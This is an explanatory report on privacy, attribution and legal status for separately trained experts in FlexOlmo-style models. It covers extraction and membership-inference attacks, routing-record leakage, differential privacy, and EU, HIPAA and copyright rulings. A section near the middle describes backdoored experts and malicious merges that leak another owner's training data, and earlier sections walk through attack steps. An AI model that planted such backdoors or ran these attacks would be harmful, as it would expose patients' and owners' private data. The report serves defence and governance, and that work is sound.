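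Tracing is more convincing for broad categories of text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Matlin and Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of its 1.26 billion training documents, across 576 categories, and estimated each one's influence on four benchmarks. Questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature and personal conversation. As a check, they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents. Its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

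Such totals still cannot be used to calculate what each source is owed. Matlin and colleagues warn that the scores of single documents do not add up to the effect of a group, for the same reason that removing experts one at a time did not account for the full 7 points. They cite an experiment on toxic language in which deleting the highest-scoring 10 per cent of training documents reduced toxic output by at most 10 per cent. They add that showing a document contributed to an output does not give anyone permission to train on it.

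*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes the problem as largely unsolved, and not only for technical reasons. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. People also disagree about what deserves credit. A newspaper's investigation clearly does and a common fact does not, but a writer's style may matter a great deal to the writer and still leave no matching words to find. Companies have started to pay anyway. According to Creative Commons, Perplexity pays publishers when its products visit, cite or act on their pages, which it can count directly. ProRata bases payments on attribution but has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check its accuracy.

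Separate training could make it easier to find the source document, though Shi and colleagues did not test this. Once a removal test had shown that the publisher's expert affected an answer, the publisher could search its own archive on its own premises, looking through millions of documents instead of billions. Keyword search might be enough where the answer contains distinctive names. The search would be harder for the code host. Creative Commons notes that influential training examples often carry no information about their authors, and if a programmer dropped the licence notice when copying a file, the code host might find the file but not whom to credit.

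## Leakage tests: what shared weights and routing records reveal

Separate training keeps an owner's documents on its premises, but the weights the owner shares were trained on those documents. An attacker might use the weights for extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce its training text. Another threat is membership inference, or working out whether a given text was in the training data. This can do harm even if none of the text is revealed. If an expert comes from a cancer clinic, anyone who learns that it was trained on a person's record also learns that the person was a patient there.

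### Extracting documents from FlexOlmo

Shi and colleagues ran one extraction test, on FlexOlmo's mathematics data. They took 10,000 documents, gave a model the first 32 tokens of each, and had it write the next 256. They made ten attempts per document, choosing tokens with some randomness, and counted the document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. They measured similarity by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

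| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Mathematics model alone | 1.6% |
| Control: a model trained 100 times over on a small dataset | 60% |

The control shows that the attack works when a model has memorised a lot. The public model's 0.1 per cent comes from documents whose opening leaves only one likely continuation, so about 150 of the 160 documents extracted from the mathematics model were recoverable because of its training. Shi and colleagues conclude that an attacker would struggle to recover much of the data but could recover a little. They consider FlexOlmo suitable for owners who can accept that risk, and recommend extra protection for anything private or sensitive.

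They also suggest that these rates are probably an upper bound, because mathematics was the smallest closed set and its expert trained on the data three times. But their own corpus figures show that the Reddit set is about half as large and that its expert trained on the text about five times. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the Reddit expert may leak more, as may the expert of any owner with little text.

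The merged model's lower leakage rate is also weak protection. The model probably leaks less because other experts influence its output, but anyone who holds the weights can switch those experts off, leaving only the mathematics expert and the public one, the pairing its owner used in training. Shi and colleagues did not test this pair; the 1.6 per cent figure comes from a full copy of the public model trained on mathematics. Users who see only a server's answers cannot isolate an expert unless the operator lets them choose which ones to use.

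The mathematics documents were web pages and problem sets, so the test provides little evidence about private text. It counts only long, nearly exact copies, so it would miss a leak that mattered to a patient, such as a name followed by a diagnosis. Ten attempts are also too few to detect rare copying reliably, because if a model reproduces a document once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

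### Whole books behind a low average

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the chance of extraction directly. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the 50 tokens that came next:

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

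If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the probability p of generating the whole passage is about 0.5 per cent. A passage counted as extractable if p was at least 0.1 per cent. The test is strict because p is close to zero for text that a model has not memorised. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

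The team applied the method to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled at random from the collection. But passages covering 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel each had at least a 1 per cent chance of extraction, and passages covering 43 per cent had at least an even chance. Given the novel's first few words, the model wrote out almost the entire book. In *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta, passages with at least a 1 per cent chance of extraction covered 0.4 per cent of the book.

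A hospital's records are less exposed than Harry Potter because people quote the books all over the web. Llama 3.1 8B also memorised far less than Llama 3.1 70B, and a FlexOlmo expert is closer in size to the smaller model. But medical staff often copy notes from one visit to the next, so some records repeat many times. Before handing over its expert, the hospital could run this test on its own records and look at the worst cases instead of the average. The test needs no repeated sampling, and only the hospital has both the weights and the original records.

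Companies that run models on their own servers can also train them to refuse requests for copied text and can filter their answers, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cautions that results from open-weight models do not carry over directly to such products. However, the memorised text remains in the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three independently developed systems, both open and closed, to expand plot summaries into full text. All three then reproduced long passages from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. An operator that protects owners' data with refusals and filters should therefore also prevent users from fine-tuning the merged model.

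### What the router rows give away

Each owner also hands over its router rows, which started as an average of its documents' embeddings. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, object that FlexOlmo exposes this average directly. That overstates the problem slightly, because training changes the rows before they leave the owner. In their own system, the owner averages its N private documents together with m public ones:

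row = N/(N + m) · (private average) + m/(N + m) · (public average)

They argue that an outsider who doesn't know N cannot recover the private average. But their experiments use 500 public documents. With that number, the private average would make up 99.5 per cent of the row for a hospital with 100,000 records, so an attacker could read it from the row without knowing N.

In the same analysis, replacing one record moves the average by at most 2B/(N + m), where B is the greatest length an embedding can have. With 100,000 records this limit is tiny, so the starting row may reveal what a hospital specialises in but very little about any one patient.

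### Finding out whether a text was used

Tests of membership inference have often been misleading because they compared texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, which a classifier can tell apart by subject or style without using the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by choosing at random which documents to add to the training data. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, as much text as one FlexOlmo owner trains on, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 similar pairs, chosen by coin toss. Ai2's original run, which used the same data apart from the insertions, served as the comparison.

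A document that the model saw once was hard to detect. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, the main method detected 3.8 per cent of the used ones. A refined score with separate thresholds for each kind of text detected 31.4 per cent. Both figures rely on Ai2's matching run, which no real attacker would have.

The false-alarm rate matters because most texts that someone checks will not have been in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate documents were used in training. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an attack wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unused documents. An attack that catches 3.8 per cent of the used documents correctly flags only about four, while one that catches 95 per cent correctly flags 95, so about half of its flags are right.

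Repetition made detection much easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers several times, the share of papers detected rose above half somewhere between four and eight exposures. FlexOlmo's Reddit expert was trained for five passes, which is in that range, although Banaei and colleagues used a much smaller model.

Testing a whole collection was even easier. With Ai2's matching run for comparison, 13 pairs of documents gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. With only the published checkpoint from before this stage of training, the same chance required 87 pairs. Anyone attacking a FlexOlmo expert has a similar checkpoint, because every participant has access to the public model. The same test could help a publisher that suspects another data owner of training on its articles. The publisher cannot search that owner's dataset, but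 it could test the owner's expert if it has similar articles that the owner cannot have used.

### What routing records add

An operator may keep routing records to find faults, balance the load on its machines or work out what each owner contributed. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WHEN ROUTING REVEALS MEMBERSHIP*, tested whether such records help an attacker who can query a model but cannot see its weights. The attack works as follows:

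1. Fine-tune several copies of the public version of the model on similar text, noting which texts each copy trained on.
2. For each text, collect measures of how well the copy predicts it, along with the average weight that the router gives each expert in each layer.
3. Train a classifier on these figures to tell the texts that a copy trained on from those it did not.
4. Apply the classifier to the target model.

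The table shows the percentage of training texts that the attack identified at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, first from the model's outputs alone and then with routing records as well.

| Model | Research papers | Code | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 86.9 → 95.3 | 85.0 → 91.3 | 93.9 → 96.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 86.1 → 93.4 | 78.6 → 86.2 | 90.7 → 94.8 |
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | 87.8 → 92.2 | 67.3 → 76.6 | 82.8 → 89.3 |

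Routing records raised the rate in all nine cases, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The outputs alone revealed most of the training texts, far more than in the OLMo 2 study, probably because a text leaves a stronger trace when a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset than when the text appears once in a long training run. Hiding the exact router weights did not help, because a list of which experts the router chose was about as useful to the attacker.

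Freezing the router during fine-tuning did not prevent the leak, although a frozen router cannot memorise anything. For OLMoE and research papers, the gain was 9.0 points with the router frozen and 8.4 without. Freezing fixes the table W in the router's scores, W·x, but fine-tuning the rest of the model changes the token's numbers, x, differently for texts the model has trained on. Part of that difference shows up in the frozen router's scores. After two rounds of fine-tuning, a classifier given only the part of x that affects the router's scores scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, whether or not the router had been frozen.

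The team tested ordinary mixture-of-experts models that it had fine-tuned, and nobody has published the same test on FlexOlmo. The mechanism should apply to FlexOlmo too, because from the second layer on, x depends on the output of experts that owners trained on private text. Freezing the public model's attention would not remove this dependence.

Adding noise to the routing records reduces the leak but also makes them less useful for attribution. Strong noise cut the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6, but the noisy records had a correlation of only 0.59 with the true ones. An operator that needs the records only for payments could store totals over many questions, which would reveal much less to an attacker than a record for each text. The chosen experts can also reveal much of what a user typed, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), so operators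 should treat the records as sensitive.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit all of these leaks in advance. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, A a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

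Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Lower values give stronger protection.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say a certain record was used. If the record was not used, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attacker's false-alarm rate. If it was used, the probability is at most e^ε times that rate, plus δ. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an attacker can correctly identify at most about 2.7 per cent of the records used when ε is 1, and 7.4 per cent when ε is 2. When ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the formula rules out almost nothing.

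To meet the definition, developers change each step of training:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

If the limit C is 1, a gradient of length 5 is scaled down to length 1. This limits how much any one example can change the weights in a step, and the noise hides whether that example was used. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so ε grows with the length of training.

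### What it costs in quality

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open model with a billion weights that Google trained from scratch using this method. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in ten billion. When the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount.

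The protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 39.1 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, and 11.2 on trivia questions. Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but has a newer design and no such protection, scored 61.0 and 39.8. Google compares VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also states a greater share of inaccurate facts than any of the ordinary Gemma models tested. This is a serious drawback for data owners because their text is valuable largely for its facts.

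Data owners would also find VaultGemma's method hard to copy because it relies on very large batches. The noise added to a batch stays the same size however many examples the batch contains, so it has less effect in a large batch. VaultGemma's batches had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 530 million tokens, compared with four million for FlexOlmo's public model. At VaultGemma's batch size, an owner's 50 billion tokens of training would last only 94 steps.

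Fine-tuning an existing model is easier to protect because the model has already learned the language. Tholoniat, Inan and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Training of Mixture of Experts Models*, were the first to fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model with differential privacy. At ε = 8, the model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.4 to 78.7 per cent.

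*RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the loss to treating the whole model as one block. The shared layers learn from every record, but each expert learns only from the records that reach it. A single clipping limit therefore suppresses the experts' gradients, and the noise overwhelms experts with few records. RAPTOR clips the shared layers and the experts separately and assigns each record to one expert. The table gives its accuracy on the same kind of model.

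| Task | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.6 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 91.2 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 91.3 | 85.9 | 84.1 |

Dm and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks on the models trained on the third task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the attacks identified 3 per cent of the training records when the model had no protection, 0.58 per cent with ε at 8 and 0.15 per cent with ε at 1. Even the weak formal guarantee of ε at 8 therefore reduced the leak considerably in practice, though each figure comes from a single run. All four tasks involve choosing between a few labels, so they show little about how well a protected expert would write or recall medical facts.

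A FlexOlmo owner would avoid some of RAPTOR's difficulties, because it trains only one expert and all its text can reach that expert. But besides protecting the training, the owner would need to add noise to the average that the router row starts from and to the classifier that picks public documents similar to the private ones for router tuning. The classifier learns what to select from the private documents, so its selection could reveal something about them, although Jiang and colleagues state that such a selection carries no private information because the selected documents are public.

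### Records, patients and institutions

A privacy guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. For VaultGemma, this is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training program could split a long document across several sequences and draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each resulting sequence separately.

A patient's notes may easily fill five such sequences. Removing the patient removes all five, which weakens the guarantee from an ε of 2 to an ε of 10, for which e^ε is about 22,000. To protect each patient as a unit, the hospital would have to combine that patient's gradients and clip them together. Because there are fewer patients than sequences and their contributions vary more, the hospital would need more noise for the same ε. If the patient also has records at another hospital in the scheme, the two values of ε add up.

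Using differential privacy to protect a whole institution makes no sense in FlexOlmo. A hospital's expert would have to come out nearly the same whether or not the hospital's data existed, so it would add nothing to the merged model. Differential privacy therefore suits a hospital that wants to protect each of its many patients better than a publisher that wants to protect its whole archive.

### Merging privately trained models

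Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data and note that each owner can decide separately whether to use it. They did not test it, and no one seems to have published a test of a routed language model whose experts were trained this way. Merging can reduce quality, but it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because calculations on protected weights reveal nothing further about the data.

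The closest evidence concerns weight averaging and similar methods. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on different tasks with differential privacy, using an ε of 4 and protecting single examples. On eight image tasks, the separate models averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 46.0 per cent when their weights were simply averaged, and to 57.5 per cent with the best of six existing merging methods. On eight language tasks, it fell from 80.6 per cent to 72.6 with simple averaging and to 74.7 with the best method.

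Liu and colleagues attribute the performance loss to clipping and noise, which move the private models further from their common starting point and make their accuracy more sensitive to small changes in the weights. To counter this, they penalize moving away from the starting point and train each model to tolerate small weight changes. This raised the best merged scores to 62.1 for images and 77.0 for language. Their main tables don't include merges of models trained without clipping and noise, so it is unclear how much of the remaining performance loss comes from privacy and how much from merging.

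FlexOlmo may cope better because it keeps the experts' weights separate and freezes the parts they share. But its experts have to learn to work with the public model during training, and noise could interfere with that. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) does not resolve this question because it considers models trained on one common dataset.

### Experts that nobody else can inspect

Because the data stays private, the publisher cannot check whether the hospital's records are accurate, or whether the code host accidentally trained on the answers to a benchmark. An expert may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so standard tests don't reveal it. According to *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), attackers create backdoors by planting examples in the training data or by interfering with the training itself. A FlexOlmo owner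 controls both the data and the training, and even an honest owner such as the code host could unknowingly train on examples planted in its customers' files.

Merging does not reliably remove such behaviour. *RogueMerge* (2026) tested four kinds of attack in which one participant contributes a malicious model. Across more than 170 merged language models and six merging methods, it found that the attacks' success did not depend on the exact settings.

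Checking each contribution before the merge may not be enough either. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which several individually harmless models produced a backdoor when merged. That attack required control of every model in the merge, which is unlikely among independent owners, and the paper studies an attacker who controls only one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) notes that many defences look for the trigger, such as an odd word in the input, and presents an attack that instead targets the merged model's safety training.

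A malicious contribution can also expose another owner's data. In *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025), researchers trained one model to answer requests for personal details and merged it with a version of Llama 2 trained to behave safely. The merged model reproduced, without error, 76 per cent of the targeted email addresses from the Llama 2 model's training data. A hospital's risk therefore depends partly on who else contributes a model.

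These studies mostly combine weights, and none of them tests FlexOlmo. FlexOlmo keeps its experts separate, so an operator can run each one beside the public model, compare the merged model's answers with and without it, and repeat safety tests on different combinations of experts. The operator can also watch for an expert that receives far more tokens than its subject would explain, and can delete a faulty expert without retraining the others. These checks will not find a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger.

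Differential privacy reduces the effect of a few planted records on an honest owner's expert, but a dishonest owner can skip the noise and claim to have added it. A successful membership attack could disprove that claim, but a failed one would not confirm it. Jiang and colleagues suggest external audits for uses such as healthcare and finance. An auditor could examine the hospital's data and training logs on its premises, then confirm that the logged training produced the file the hospital sends.

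## Courts and regulators: whether trained weights count as the data

A data owner that trains an expert on its own premises still has to send the weights to whoever assembles the merged model. If those weights legally count as a copy of the training data, a hospital that sends its expert discloses patient records, and a publisher that does so distributes copies of its articles. If the weights count as something new, many of the rules that kept the data on site don't apply to them. The main decisions all concern ordinary models, so applying them to a separately trained expert requires some inference.

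### The European test for an anonymous model

EU data protection law covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, whether a trained model is anonymous. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and a model is not anonymous if someone can extract that data by reasonable means.

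A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the likelihood is "insignificant" both that somebody extracts training data about a person from the weights and that the model gives out such data in answer to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it. The assessment covers every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. It also allows for the chance that the model reaches people who were never meant to have it.

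The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. A hospital's expert would fail if it reproduced 0.7 per cent of the patients' notes, the rate in FlexOlmo's extraction test on mathematics. The authority must also consider direct access to the weights, which the hospital shares. Filters on the model's answers don't protect against someone who has the weights. But the EDPB accepts that an authority may judge an internal model, open only to employees, differently from a published one. An expert on a closed server therefore has a better chance of passing than one that anybody can download.

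The Board suggests evidence such as removing personal data before training, using differential privacy, and testing the model against extraction and membership inference attacks. It cautions that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks tested. It also wants developers to compare the amount of training data with the number of weights. This comparison could count against a hospital that trains a full FlexOlmo expert, with 4.3 billion weights, on a modest archive. A small adapter like FlexMoRE's would be easier to defend.

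The opinion is guidance for the authorities, not a court judgment. It doesn't cover the stricter rules for health data, except for a reminder that the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. If a hospital's expert model failed the anonymity test, the hospital would need both a legal basis and one of those exceptions to send it.

### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the Board's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information reached the opposite conclusion in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). According to the paper, language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not data processing.

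The argument is based on tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model's weights record only how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The EU's Court of Justice has treated coded strings such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those strings exist to identify a particular person or thing. In the Commissioner's view, neither the fragments nor the relations between them do this. The paper cites similar guidance from the Danish data protection authority, which compares a model to a statistical report.

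The obvious objection is that attackers can extract training data from a model. The Hamburg Commissioner replies that extraction takes expertise and money, that an attacker needs the original data to confirm a result, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. These points matter because, under the Court's case law, a person counts as identifiable only if the method of identifying them is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort.

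This reply is weak for a shared expert because the recipient already has the weights and has no safeguard to bypass. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost an entire novel from its first few words, which took no special skill once they knew which book to try. A leaked name and diagnosis can also hurt a patient even if nobody confirms them. The point about fragments would apply equally to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers for separate letters, so the test should be whether someone can recover the series.

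Other authorities disagree with Hamburg, as datenrecht.ch notes. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, holds that numbers encoding data can identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The authority expects providers to assess whether a system's output could disclose personal data to third parties.

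Hamburg's view would exempt only the finished expert. The hospital still needs a legal basis for the training itself, because the records it trains on are personal data.

### A narrower definition that has not become law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, on which this dispute depends. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have added three sentences to the definition, as Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation or a later recipient could.

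The Court of Justice had already moved partway in this direction in September 2025, when it ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Commission's text would have gone further by letting an operator with no practical means of extracting records from the hospital's expert model treat the model as non-personal data and pass it on to someone who did have the means.

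The member states rejected the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their negotiating position of 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position at the time, and final negotiations cannot begin until it does. The existing definition therefore still applies.

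A working paper from the Council of the EU describes another part of the package, the Commission's proposed exception for sensitive data, such as health data, that remains in an AI system by accident. The exception would apply only to developers who do not aim to process such data. A hospital that trains a medical expert does aim to process health data, so the exception as the Commission proposed it would not help.

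### What HIPAA would ask of a shared expert

The American health privacy law HIPAA protects identifiable health information "in any form or medium", a phrase broad enough to include weights. The law does not cover de-identified information, and its Privacy Rule offers two ways to de-identify data.

The first, called safe harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove. They relate to patients and their relatives, employers and household members, and include names, phone numbers, record numbers and all dates more precise than a year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Nobody can search 4.3 billion weights for phone numbers, so the checklist makes sense only for the notes, before training. An expert trained on notes that passed it would presumably be de-identified too. But software can miss people and places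 that doctors mention mid-sentence in free text, and removing the dates also removes much of what the notes show about the course of an illness.

The other way is for a person with suitable statistical training to determine that the risk of identification is very small, and to document the analysis. This could apply to the finished expert model, with extraction tests as part of the evidence. The rule covers identification by an "anticipated recipient" who may combine the information with other sources, which is narrower than the European test covering anyone reasonably likely to try. A hospital that sends its expert model to one operator under contract therefore has to consider far fewer recipients than one that publishes it.

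HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records to create de-identified information, so it appears to allow training an expert for that purpose if the expert qualifies as de-identified. If the expert doesn't qualify, the hospital could still send it to a business associate, a contractor working on the hospital's behalf. But the contractor probably couldn't offer the expert to the publisher and the code host, because it would be allowed to use the expert only in its work for the hospital.

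The health department's 2012 guidance on de-identification does not give a number for a "very small" risk or discuss model weights, and no later federal guidance appears to do either. How the rule applies to an expert model therefore has to be inferred from its text.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

Copyright law restricts the copying of protected works, and a German court has found such a copy in a model's weights. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

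The court first had to establish what the models contained, so it compared the original lyrics with the output from simple prompts, according to the editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, according to PwC's summary, *LG München*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the judges also noted that the probabilities of the tokens in memorised text were often close to 100 per cent. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99 per cent, a model reproduces the whole passage correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

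The LG München I then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are a copy. Under German law, a copy must have a physical form and let people perceive the work, even if only indirectly with the help of a device. The court found that the weights meet both conditions. It did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values, because EU law covers reproduction by any means and in any form. For copyright, the court rejected much the same argument that the Hamburg Commissioner had accepted for personal data.

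OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling a training dataset, but not the memorisation that followed, because lyrics that stay in a finished model no longer serve any analysis (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also held OpenAI liable for the infringing output, although users had typed the prompts.

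The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, confirmed on 31 July 2026 that the appeal was continuing. Förster (2026) cites one legal scholar who finds the reasoning on memorisation convincing at its core and another, Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work.

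The same Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy the songs in question to train a model, and expressly covers copying in the United States. Each violation can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros. That judgment is not final either, but it suggests that training abroad may not protect a developer from a German court.

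### Getty Images and the "infringing copy"

A week before the first Munich judgment, the English High Court decided a case about Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the images the model produced after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains.

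The main remaining copyright question was about importing the model. British law forbids knowingly importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights involved copying its photographs, so the weights were an infringing copy even if they contained no photographs.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, partly because the statute already counts electronic storage as copying (Paul Weiss, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). But she rejected the rest of the claim. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), she held that it was not enough that the photographs were copied while the model was being made. An infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and although training on the photographs had changed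 the weights, the weights had never contained one.

The two courts started from different facts. GEMA had shown that the model reproduced the lyrics almost unchanged. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty, by contrast, did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The English judgment therefore does not settle the case of a model proven to have memorised a work, which might well be an infringing copy in England too.

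The two courts reached different results, but both considered whether the weights contained the work. If an article improved the publisher's expert but nobody can recover it, neither judgment gives the publisher a copyright claim over the weights. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending, so the English position may also change.

### What the hospital and the publisher could argue

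The hospital is safest if its expert does not legally count as its records, whereas the publisher keeps more control if its expert contains copies of its articles, because the operator then needs a licence. The table's entries for each are inferences from the rules.

| Owner | Best argument when handing over the expert | What withdrawal could require |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital in the EU | Nobody can reasonably extract a patient's data, even with the weights | Deletion of the expert if it contains personal data; otherwise only what the contract says |
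| Hospital in the United States | A qualified person has documented a very small risk of identification | Only what the contract says |
| Publisher in Germany | The expert contains memorised articles, so storing it requires a licence | An end to storing the expert, if the publisher can prove memorisation |
| Publisher in England | The contract limits what the operator may do | Only what the contract says, unless a court finds stored copies |

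In the first row, the hospital has to argue that its expert is anonymous in order to send it freely. If that argument succeeds, the GDPR no longer applies to the expert, so neither the hospital nor its patients can later use the GDPR to demand its deletion. A hospital that wants to send the expert freely and still be able to have it deleted should write the duty to delete into the contract.

Users of the secure environments under the European health data law may download only non-personal data, so the anonymity test would probably also determine whether weights can leave. A developer would have to convince the public body in charge that the expert passes the test. Every expert would pass on Hamburg's view, but some would fail on the Board's.

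If the expert does contain personal data and the hospital had no right to train on it, the EDPB explains that the authority may order the developer to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. The authority has to choose a proportionate measure and may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Separate training has a legal advantage here, although no authority seems to have ruled on it. A serious violation by one contributor could put the whole of an ordinary model at risk, whereas the authority could order the operator of a merged model to delete one expert. A single patient's right to erasure would likewise affect only the hospital's expert.

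The law may also be less strict than the technical standard for removal. Router tuning leaves faint traces of a departed expert in the other owners' rows. The GDPR's test is whether anyone can obtain information about a person from what is left, and slight shifts in a few thousand numbers per row are unlikely to reveal a patient. In other respects the law is stricter. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the hospital might have to contact everyone who had received its expert.

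The publisher's position depends on what it can prove, so it should test its expert with prompts that a reader might type and keep the results. The Munich court relied on simple prompts, whereas FlexOlmo's extraction test gives the model the first 32 tokens of the article. The publisher should also check whose text it is sending, because an archive usually contains agency reports and freelance work that the publisher may print but not license to others. If the expert has memorised those, then under the Munich court's reasoning, handing it over would be unlicensed copying, and the agency could sue both the operator and the publisher. The code host runs the same risk with its customers' files.

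### Who answers for the merged model

The operator cannot look at the data, but it may still be responsible for how the owners used it. Under the GDPR, an organisation that deploys someone else's model containing personal data must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The EDPB expects the organisation to ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation, and to check more thoroughly when the risks to people are greater. The operator can do this using the hospital's permits, impact assessment and test results. If the expert model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, though the hospital can still face penalties for the training.

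The EU's AI Act adds duties for the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Under Article 53, the provider must

- document the model for the authorities, including where the training data came from and how it was selected
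- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who reserve their rights against text and data mining
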